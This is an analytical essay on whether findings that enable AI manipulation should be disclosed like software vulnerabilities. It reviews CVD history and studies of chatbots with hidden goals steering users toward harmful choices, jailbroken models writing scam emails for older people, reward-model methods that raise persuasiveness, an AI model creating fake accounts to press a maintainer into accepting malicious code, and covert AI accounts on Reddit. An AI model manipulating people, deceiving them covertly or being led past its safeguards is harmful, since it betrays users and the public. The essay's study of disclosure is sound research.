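# Should findings that enable AI manipulation be disclosed like software vulnerabilities?

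## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed, and why

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way to handle a newly found security flaw in software. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes the details once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes all the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Security researchers and software companies argued over the two for years before CVD became normal, and they still argue over its details.

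Research on AI and persuasion raises a similar problem. A study may show how to train a chatbot to be more persuasive, or which tactics work on which people. Such results help both people who want to guard against manipulation (covert influence that serves a hidden aim) and people who want to practise it. Whether coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) would suit these findings depends on what makes it work for software.

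### One flaw from discovery to publication

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went through the whole process in one week of April 2014. A small group of developers maintained OpenSSL, and a large share of the world's web servers used it. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that a connection is still alive. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other side sends the same message back. From March 2012, released versions of OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. Anyone could send a single byte, state that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the adjacent server memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

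Neel Mehta, of Google's security team, found the missing check and reported it privately to the OpenSSL project on 1 April. The developers confirmed the flaw and prepared a fix. Within days, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw and told Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL. Two discoveries in a week made it seem more likely that an attacker would find the flaw too. On 7 April the project released a corrected version and an advisory that identified the flaw as CVE-2014-0160, its number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known software flaws. Server operators then had to install the new version and replace any keys that might have leaked. Some were too slow, and soon after publication an attacker used Heartbleed to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

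Mehta and the Codenomicon engineers were the finders. OpenSSL was the vendor, which in this field means whoever makes the product and can change it, whether a company or a volunteer project. The Finnish centre was a coordinator, which passes on reports and helps the parties agree on timing. The users were the server operators and everyone whose passwords went through those servers.

Disclosing a vulnerability usually takes longer than a week. Under Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), which gave the practice its current name, the finder can report a flaw to the vendor, a coordinator or a private service that will pass the report on. The vendor then gets a chance to diagnose the flaw and offer a tested update, a workaround or another remedy before anyone publishes the details. The agreed period of silence between report and publication is called the embargo.

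Vendors spend much of the embargo testing the fix. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, explained in the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that checking whether a fix closes a simple vulnerability is typically very fast, but checking that it breaks nothing else takes longer. For Microsoft, even a 1% failure rate could affect millions of customers. Vendors sometimes show the proposed fix to the finder, who can tell them whether it covers the whole problem.

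The embargo can end early if attackers are already using the flaw. The finder and vendor may then publish before a fix exists, emphasizing how users can protect themselves. It can also end early if the vendor does not respond. In that case, Moussouris suggested that the finder first publish a limited advisory, with workarounds but no working attack code, before resorting to full details.

### The full-disclosure debate

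In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws mostly told the vendor privately and did not publish them. Bruce Schneier described the problems with this approach in his monthly security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001). The CERT Coordination Center, founded in 1988, collected reports, verified them, alerted vendors and published once a fix was available. CERT would not publish without a fix, so vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers with legal action or smeared them for announcing that a flaw existed, even when the announcement left out the details.

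Researchers who were tired of this began publishing full details of vulnerabilities on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which attackers also read. Journalists picked up the stories, and vendors rushed to release patches so they would have good news to announce.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001), Culp, the head of Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws. Culp pointed to five worms from the previous year, Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, and put their damage at billions of dollars. Each worm exploited a flaw for which someone had already published such instructions, and some of the worms' authors had copied the published code outright, down to the file names.

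Culp also disputed the supposed benefits of full disclosure. He argued that administrators can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, and that publication had not scared users into protecting themselves. Few had installed the patches for the flaws, which had been available for up to a year when the worms struck. Culp recommended that whoever finds a flaw tell the vendor, work with it on a patch, and then publish which products the flaw affects, how much damage it allows and what users should do, but not how to carry out the attack.

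The worms are good evidence that attackers use published attack code, but weaker evidence for keeping flaws secret until a patch exists, because in these cases patches existed. A longer embargo would have changed little unless users had installed the updates.

Schneier replied the next month with an idea called the window of exposure, which is the area under a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. Danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads and at the public announcement, and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people carry out the attack. A patch brings the danger down, though never to zero, since many machines go unpatched. Both camps want the window to be small. Secrecy keeps the danger lower while the secret holds, whereas publication raises it for a time but may bring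 it down sooner, because the vendor hurries to release a patch.

Schneier judged from the record of the previous eight years or so that publishing flaws had worked better than keeping them secret. Attackers sometimes knew of a flaw for months before the vendor did, so secrecy often kept only defenders from learning of it. Publishing partial details did not work either, because vendors dismissed them. When the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system, HDCP, but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. Buyers could not judge who was right. Demonstration code also let outsiders check that a patch had fixed the flaw.

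Yet the defence of full disclosure came with large exceptions. Schneier wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then keep to the date, and agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. Schneier also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems "that cannot be easily fixed" and whose abuse would cause serious harm, with air traffic control as the example. So even the best-known defender of publication accepted that the case for it weakens when no fix is in prospect. (Neither man was a neutral observer. Culp worked for the vendor that critics blamed most, and Schneier was the founder of a security company.)

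Why vendors fix flaws remained in dispute. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier argued that a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the company that sold the software, so the vendor will treat it as a public relations problem, and finders can get a patch by making that problem worse. By then many finders were telling vendors privately before publishing, a practice called "responsible disclosure". Schneier approved, but only because finders could still threaten full disclosure. The security blog Shostack + Friends, in *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), had already made a similar correction to an earlier, blunter statement by Schneier, arguing that vendors respond to the threat of publication and its effect on their customers. If that is right, a finder can apply most of the pressure without publishing early, provided the vendor believes the threat.

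Microsoft stopped using the term "responsible disclosure" in July 2010. Most vendors used it to mean telling only the vendor until a patch was issued, however long that took, and the name implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Moussouris called it too subjective and wanted a term that described the work. The policy itself changed little, and the director of Microsoft's response centre told Computerworld, "This isn't a drastic departure at all". The main addition was the rule for attacks already under way. Moussouris favoured using an attack as the trigger because many independent parties can observe one.

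Microsoft's version had no fixed deadline. The finder and vendor were to agree on a timeframe, and Microsoft asked finders to be flexible when a fix took longer than expected. This left the vendor with much of the control over the disclosure date.

### Deadlines

Fixed deadlines took some of that control away. In 2001, CERT was already giving vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing a secrecy period of 30 days. The best-known deadline today is set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. Each report it sends to a vendor includes a notice that the bug "is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline" (Google Project Zero, 2019).

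The team has adjusted the rule several times. Early on it published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed the deadline, which caused a row. In February 2015, as MacRumors reported in *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), it added a 14-day grace period for vendors who had a patch scheduled. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days by default even if the patch came early, in the hope of more thorough fixes and better uptake. The present model, "90+30", dates from 2021. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the dates, counted from the day of the private report:

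| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Misses day 90 but, with a grace period, releases a patch by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Releases no patch in time | Day 90 |
| Patches within 7 days a flaw that attackers already use | 30 days after the patch |

The extra 30 days give users time to install the patch before attackers can read how the flaw works. If the vendor misses the deadline, its users lose that time and are at greater risk of attack.

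In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explained that many of the flaws it finds are in chips and the software that drives them, which other companies build into phones and computers. The chip maker may have a fix ready long before those companies pass it on, a delay Willis called the upstream patch gap. Willis wrote that the flaw is fixed for users only when they download and install the update. The early notice alerts the downstream companies that a flaw has been reported and a fix may follow.

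### Whether publication makes vendors move

By about the start of 2020, vendors were meeting Project Zero's 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Project Zero figures quoted in Security Magazine. That figure has no comparison group. Some of those vendors would have fixed the flaws as quickly without a deadline, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a stranger.

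The best-known attempt at a comparison is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It found that public disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If that likelihood were otherwise constant over time, which is a simplification, disclosure would cut the average wait for a patch to about two fifths of its previous length. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

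Comparisons of patch times for public and private flaws need care because finders choose which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzes data the team had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch than flaws known only to the vendor, the reverse of what the pressure theory predicts. The post suggests that finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor with a Cox model, a standard regression for waiting times, it concludes that private reports took about 35% longer to patch, or 63% in a later version.

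That conclusion looks doubtful. In a Cox model of time to patch, a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner, and the post's main coefficient for private reporting is positive. For a flaw of average severity, its coefficients imply that private reports had about 2.8 times the patching hazard of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the last year fits the theory that publicity speeds patches. The model also explains little of the variation, so these ratios are weak evidence too. The post does show that the result depends heavily on the adjustment for severity. The estimate by Arora and colleagues is still the best available, but it describes vendors of more than twenty years ago, before fixed deadlines like Project Zero's.

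A faster patch does not settle whether the public is better off. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it is, and compared reporting a flaw with keeping quiet about it. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the fix and the public notice come out together, and attackers go after everyone who is slow to patch. Call the cost of those intrusions $C_{pub}$. If the researcher stays silent and no attacker ever finds the flaw, the cost is zero. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, costing $C_{priv}$, and then the flaw comes to light and the public phase follows anyway. With $p_r$ as the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

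$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public phase, rediscovery has to be more than 80% likely for reporting to reduce the expected damage. Rescorla expected the secret phase to do fairly little damage, since large-scale attacks get noticed, and the public phase to do a lot, since users patch slowly.

Rescorla estimated $p_r$, the probability that someone else would rediscover a flaw, from ICAT, a US government index of published flaws, as it stood in May 2003. If researchers are using up a limited stock of flaws, discoveries in any one release of a program should become rarer as it ages, and someone else would probably have found any given flaw in time. If the rate of discovery stays level, the stock is practically endless and rediscovery is rare. Discoveries showed no statistically significant decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris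 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Under the assumptions most favourable to disclosure, the half-life of undiscovered flaws was roughly two and a half years.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) answered with better data on a single system. It took 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each one to the date it entered the source code. Of these, 87 were already in the version the study started from. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became rarer over time, but the decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. That is close to Rescorla's most generous figure, so the two studies differ less on the speed of the decline than on whether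 there is one. Software whose developers care less about security may improve more slowly than OpenBSD.

Neither study tested whether publicity prompts vendors to act. Rescorla set that argument aside in a footnote, saying there was no good data for it, and the estimate by Arora and colleagues came later. Rescorla's conclusion was also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers routine new examples of known kinds of flaw, and does not rule out research into new kinds of flaw or into defences. It also depends on slow patching. Rescorla noted that automatic updates would lower $C_{pub}$ and make disclosure more attractive, and many devices now update themselves. The inequality is useful even to someone who doubts the 2003 data, because it shows what a finder has to believe for reporting a flaw to make sense.

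### What CVD takes for granted

CVD rests on five assumptions. They hold for most software flaws, though not for all.

1. The flaw has an owner. Someone makes the product, and a finder can learn who it is, with a coordinator's help if need be. Without an owner there is nobody to notify.

2. The owner can fix it. Programmers put the error into the code and programmers can take it out, or at least offer a workaround. An embargo is time for that work. Where no fix is possible, waiting only postpones the harm, which is why Schneier made an exception for critical systems that are hard to repair.

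3. The fix reaches users. The worms of 2001 spread through machines whose owners had ignored patches for months, and Project Zero's 30 extra days and early notices are both attempts to shorten the delay.

4. Others may find the flaw anyway. This is Rescorla's $p_r$. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but if nobody else were ever going to find a flaw, silence would cost nothing and publication would only arm attackers.

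5. Publication puts pressure on the owner. Vendors bear little of the harm that their flaws cause, so a deadline works only if missing it costs them customers or reputation.

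## What a manipulation-enabling finding contains

A manipulation-enabling finding is a research result that would help someone use AI to manipulate people. The research may be about persuasion in general, which means using communication, honest or not, to change someone's beliefs or choices. A technique that makes an honest chatbot more convincing will probably work for a dishonest one too.

Whether anyone can repair the weakness depends on where it lies. There are four possibilities:

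- A model finding concerns a deployed AI model that manipulates its users, or that helps someone manipulate other people.
- A method finding concerns a way of training or prompting models that makes them more persuasive.
- A platform finding concerns a website or service that fails to notice AI persuaders among its users.
- A susceptibility finding concerns people: which of them yield to which kind of influence, whatever system delivers it.

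A single paper often contains more than one of these.

Security researchers also distinguish the description of a bug from exploit code. For Heartbleed, the description was that a length check was missing, and an exploit was a short program that sent a message with a false length and saved the reply. Culp's advice to withhold attack instructions makes sense if turning a description into an exploit takes skill and time. In persuasion research, the description is a claim such as "this tactic works on these people", and the exploit is anything a person without expertise could use, such as a prompt, a trained model or a ready-made message. The amount of work needed to turn the description into an exploit varies a lot between studies.

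### Models that manipulate, or help someone else do it

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how an ordinary chatbot with a hidden goal can influence people's decisions. Each of the 233 participants was given three imaginary decisions, either about money (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or about feelings (such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend). Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options, talked with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

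All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral one had instructions to act in the user's interest, and a manipulative one to steer the user covertly towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of eleven tactics from the psychological literature, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table gives the share of decisions in which the participant switched to a harmful option.

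| Assistant | Decisions about money | Decisions about feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two money figures. Those must be mistakes, since only the table's figures add up to 100% with the other outcomes and match the study's overall rate of 49.4% for money decisions.) A switch from one harmful option to another counts too. Some participants preferred a harmful option from the start and stuck with it. With these included, about 85% of the money decisions in the hidden-goal group ended with a harmful favourite, compared with about 52% in the neutral group.

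The list of tactics made no measurable difference, and Sabour and colleagues concluded that a hidden objective is enough. That conclusion is a little too strong. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Besides its hidden objective, the manipulative assistant without the list also had a profile of the user's personality, a points system that rewarded success, and instructions to think about the user's beliefs and vulnerabilities before each reply. The experiment shows that adding a list of named tactics to these makes little difference.

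Most participants did not notice the assistant's hidden goal. In the money decisions, 87% of those with the hidden-goal assistant called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the assistant also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. The tactics may have made the ulterior motive easier to detect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The weakness is that GPT-4o, when given a hidden commercial or personal goal, will pursue it against the user's interests. The exploit is a prompt. Since a sophisticated prompt did no better than a simpler one, anyone who reads a description of the weakness has most of what they need to write the exploit, which is partly why Sabour and colleagues were willing to publish their prompts. The participants' decisions were hypothetical, however, and people might take more care with their own money.

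Some later work supports this. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), harmful hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs significantly more than prosocial ones did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro, so the finder was also the vendor. They gave Gemini a covert goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive the participant or invent information. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could commit a small amount of money to their decision, which is a firmer test than a rating.

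Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the model it tested changed people's beliefs and behaviour, and that it used manipulative tactics most often when explicitly told to. But how often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed beliefs or behaviour, so a vendor that counts manipulative phrases in transcripts may not learn how dangerous a model is. The vendor may also train away the phrases without reducing the model's influence.

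Models can also help one person deceive another. The most practical evidence comes from phishing, in which a criminal sends a message meant to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving up a password. In a 2024 trial, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues had AI tools research 101 volunteers online and write each a tailored email, a technique called spear phishing. Of the people who got a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for generic phishing emails was 12%.

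In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) covered the whole path from the chatbot to the victim. They sent 240 requests to six leading models of the time, asking for scam messages aimed at older people. Some requests were blunt, some left out the criminal purpose, and others claimed a legitimate reason or told the model that its safety filters were off. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least one of these types of request 70% of the time or more. Even a much lower rate would offer little protection, since a scammer can reword the request and try again.

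They then sent AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Meta's models wrote 91 of the emails, 8 of which got clicks. Three of Grok's 83 emails and one of Claude's 22 also got clicks, while DeepSeek's 40 and GPT's 33 got none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The study counted a click as a successful attack, though many people who click would stop before handing over money. But the volunteers knew they were in a study and received several emails within days, which may have made them more careful.

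Failed refusals are the findings in this section that most resemble software bugs. The flaw is that a given model writes scam messages when the request takes a certain form. The exploit is the wording of the request, and the vendor can reproduce the problem by sending it again. The vendor can then train the model to refuse, but it cannot recall the scam emails the model has already written, which will work as well as before.

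### Methods that make a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the fullest account of what makes chatbots persuasive. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade a participant to agree with a position on one issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, in average agreement afterwards between people a model had tried to persuade and people it had not. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

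Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and talking with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first experiment again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

They then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
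|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a plain request to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Further training of Llama models on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| A reward model that picks the replies, with Llama models | 2.32 |
| A reward model that picks the replies, with commercial models | 0.63 |
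| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

A reward model is a second model that scores the output of the first. To build one, the team took 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the candidates and $R$ is the predicted change in opinion, the participant sees

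$$r^* = \underset{r_i}{\arg\max}\; R(h, r_i), \qquad k \geq 12$$

The method gives the chatbot twelve or more attempts at each reply without changing the chatbot, so it helps most when the attempts differ in quality. That may be why commercial models gained less, since their developers' training could make their answers more alike.

The most worrying result concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download its parameters, and Meta cannot change or withdraw the copies. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint that the reward model raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. They warned that people with little computing power could use such techniques to get around the safeguards on commercial systems.

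In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg loosely described this as fine-tuning very small models to match massive proprietary ones. But fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations made no significant difference. The gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Someone who copied the experiment exactly would therefore still depend on OpenAI, which could notice and refuse. An open-weight model could presumably serve as the reward model instead, though perhaps less well.

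This method is easy to describe but hard to reproduce. It trains a reward model on measured opinion change and uses it to choose among a dozen replies. Exploiting it requires the trained reward model, or the tens of thousands of conversations needed to train one, each with a real person whose opinion was measured before and after. Few people who read a description of the method would have the resources to collect those conversations, but anyone who obtained them could skip that work.

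With prompting there is almost no distance at all. The team tried eight strategies, and the best one simply told the model to supply facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a plain request to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than the plain request, and so did deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences. The models' persuasiveness largely followed the number of checkable claims they made, with each additional claim adding about 0.3 points. To publish this result is to publish the method, since the reader needs only to ask the model for more facts. (The advantage may not hold for every model.)

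Although the study is about methods, its figures for model size include a finding about a particular model. This finding is closer to an ordinary bug report because it has a vendor, a version number and a measured change for the worse. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, while the team's fitted curve predicted a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundred times as much training computation. The two versions are thought to be equally large, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training, which the company does not describe in detail. According to the preprint, the newer version's claims were also accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points.

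Accuracy fell in other comparisons too. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered Llama's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

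The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the team prompted the largest Llama model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. This makes the method hard to classify. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy and gets some facts wrong is not manipulating anyone in the usual sense, but the same reward model would also work for a chatbot whose aim is hidden.

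The estimated effect was 15.9 points with the best combination of model, prompt, personalization and training, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to an election, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged. Their participants were paid, and people outside a survey may not want to spend nine minutes in a demanding political discussion with a machine. The long, fact-filled conversations that worked best are probably the hardest to get people to have. There may also be a psychological limit to how far people can be moved. The effects of a software flaw are easier to predict. A researcher who tests an exploit on one unpatched server has a good idea of what it will do to the next, whereas an effect of 9 points in a survey could be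 much smaller in a campaign.

### Platforms that miss AI persuaders

Evidence about platforms is thinner. The best-known case is the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, in which AI accounts argued with members of a debating forum for months before the researchers told the moderators. In July 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that human vigilance stopped the attempt.

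The weakness in both cases is that one operator could run several accounts that looked like separate people. The exploit would be a working procedure for creating such accounts and keeping them undetected. Neither case included a measurement of how many AI accounts a platform catches. A platform could measure that by having testers run a known number of them and counting how many it removes. It could then change its checks and repeat the test, much as a software vendor would.

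### Who yields to what

Susceptibility findings have no such owner, and they are easy to overstate. Sabour and colleagues looked for traits associated with bad decisions and found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful choices about money. For decisions about feelings, people who cared more about returning favours and following social norms did better.

A manipulator could not do much with these results. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 personal and situational factors for each of the two kinds of decision, 54 in all. Only these two were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Their statistical model also estimated a single effect of self-esteem across all three assistants, including the neutral one, so it shows that people with low self-esteem chose worse after talking with an AI, but not that they were easier to manipulate.

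Age was the trait that most concerned Heiding and Lermen, but they had no younger group for comparison, so their 11% figure does not show that older people click more. Comparing it with the 54% from the 2024 trial does not help, because the volunteers in that trial got emails based on research about them personally, while the seniors got variations on a few templates.

Larger studies suggest that susceptibility depends heavily on the setting. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries and between topics. Google DeepMind noted that the model was least successful on health, and concluded that success in one area does not predict success in another. A result about which Americans are swayed by a chatbot on investments may therefore not reliably predict who is swayed in India, or even which of the same Americans are swayed on medicine.

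Studies of personalization point in different directions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also age, gender, party and other details. This added less than half a point to persuasion on average and never more than one. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)*, personal details did seem to matter. One group rated AI-written emails based on public social media data, and another rated real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious. Among 35 of the AI-written emails, the better personalized an email was, the less suspicious people found it (a rank correlation of −0.49). The study measured ratings rather than clicks, and the correlation does not prove that the personal details caused the trust. But a familiar detail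 plausibly does more to make a stranger's email look genuine than to make a political argument convincing, which could explain the different results.

A susceptibility finding identifies a group and a tactic. To exploit it, a manipulator also needs a way to pick out members of the group and a message that works on them. Age is easy to find or guess from public data, while self-esteem is hard to judge without a questionnaire or a long conversation. A solid result about age would therefore be more dangerous to publish than an equally solid one about self-esteem.

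So far, AI models can predict only moderately well who will yield to manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, language models predicted how far a conversation would change someone's beliefs. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5 and consistently underestimated the size of the change. For now, a manipulator who wants to find out reliably whether a message works on a group of people has to try it on them.

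## Testing on people

Like manipulators, researchers can find out whether a message works only by trying it on people. Security researchers, by contrast, can usually test a flaw without involving anyone else. To check Heartbleed, anyone could install an old copy of OpenSSL on a spare computer and attack it.

### What a safe harbour covers

Researchers sometimes have to test software on someone else's live service, and they then risk being sued or charged with hacking. Many organizations therefore publish rules for outside researchers, which typically list the systems they may test, forbid harming users or taking their data, and ask for a prompt report. In return, the organization offers a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to sue. HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for other organizations, defines good-faith security research as accessing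 a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The findings must also be used mainly to make such systems safer. HackerOne advises that the organization should not be the only judge of good faith and should not withdraw the promise afterwards.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, thinks this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Talking a chatbot into writing a scam is not much like breaking into a computer, but it usually violates the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman,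 Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening such bans.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) set out two promises that developers could make. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone whose research followed its disclosure policy, and would waive its terms of use for that research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would also hear appeals and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for researchers.

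Developers had adopted only parts of this by 2026. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers tests of a model's unintended outputs and ways around its safety measures. Organizations have to opt in, whereas the company's older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. Even the older one is far from universal. In pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, 171 had adopted it, or 29%. (These belong to organizations of all kinds, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI developers.)

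The largest developers have kept more control. CyberScoop reported in January that OpenAI selects outside testers by application and commissions their work. Anthropic's policy defined good faith as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asked researchers to notify the company before disclosing one. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme that rewards reports of abuse and safety risks even when they are not security vulnerabilities, but paying for reports does not commit the company to leaving every good-faith researcher's account alone.

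A company can waive only its own rights. If a researcher uses one company's model to write to people on another company's website, the model's developer can promise not to sue the researcher or close their account. It cannot make those promises for the website, set aside privacy law, or consent on behalf of the people who read the messages.

### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich experiment tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who had planned the project at the University of Zurich joined these debates through AI accounts, without telling the forum. They stayed anonymous, and described their results in an extended abstract,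 *Can AI Change Your View?*

Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three groups. In the first, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament. The researchers said that one of them checked every comment for harmful content. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

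| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details of the poster | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The team profiled strangers without their permission, and the personal details made a difference of about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

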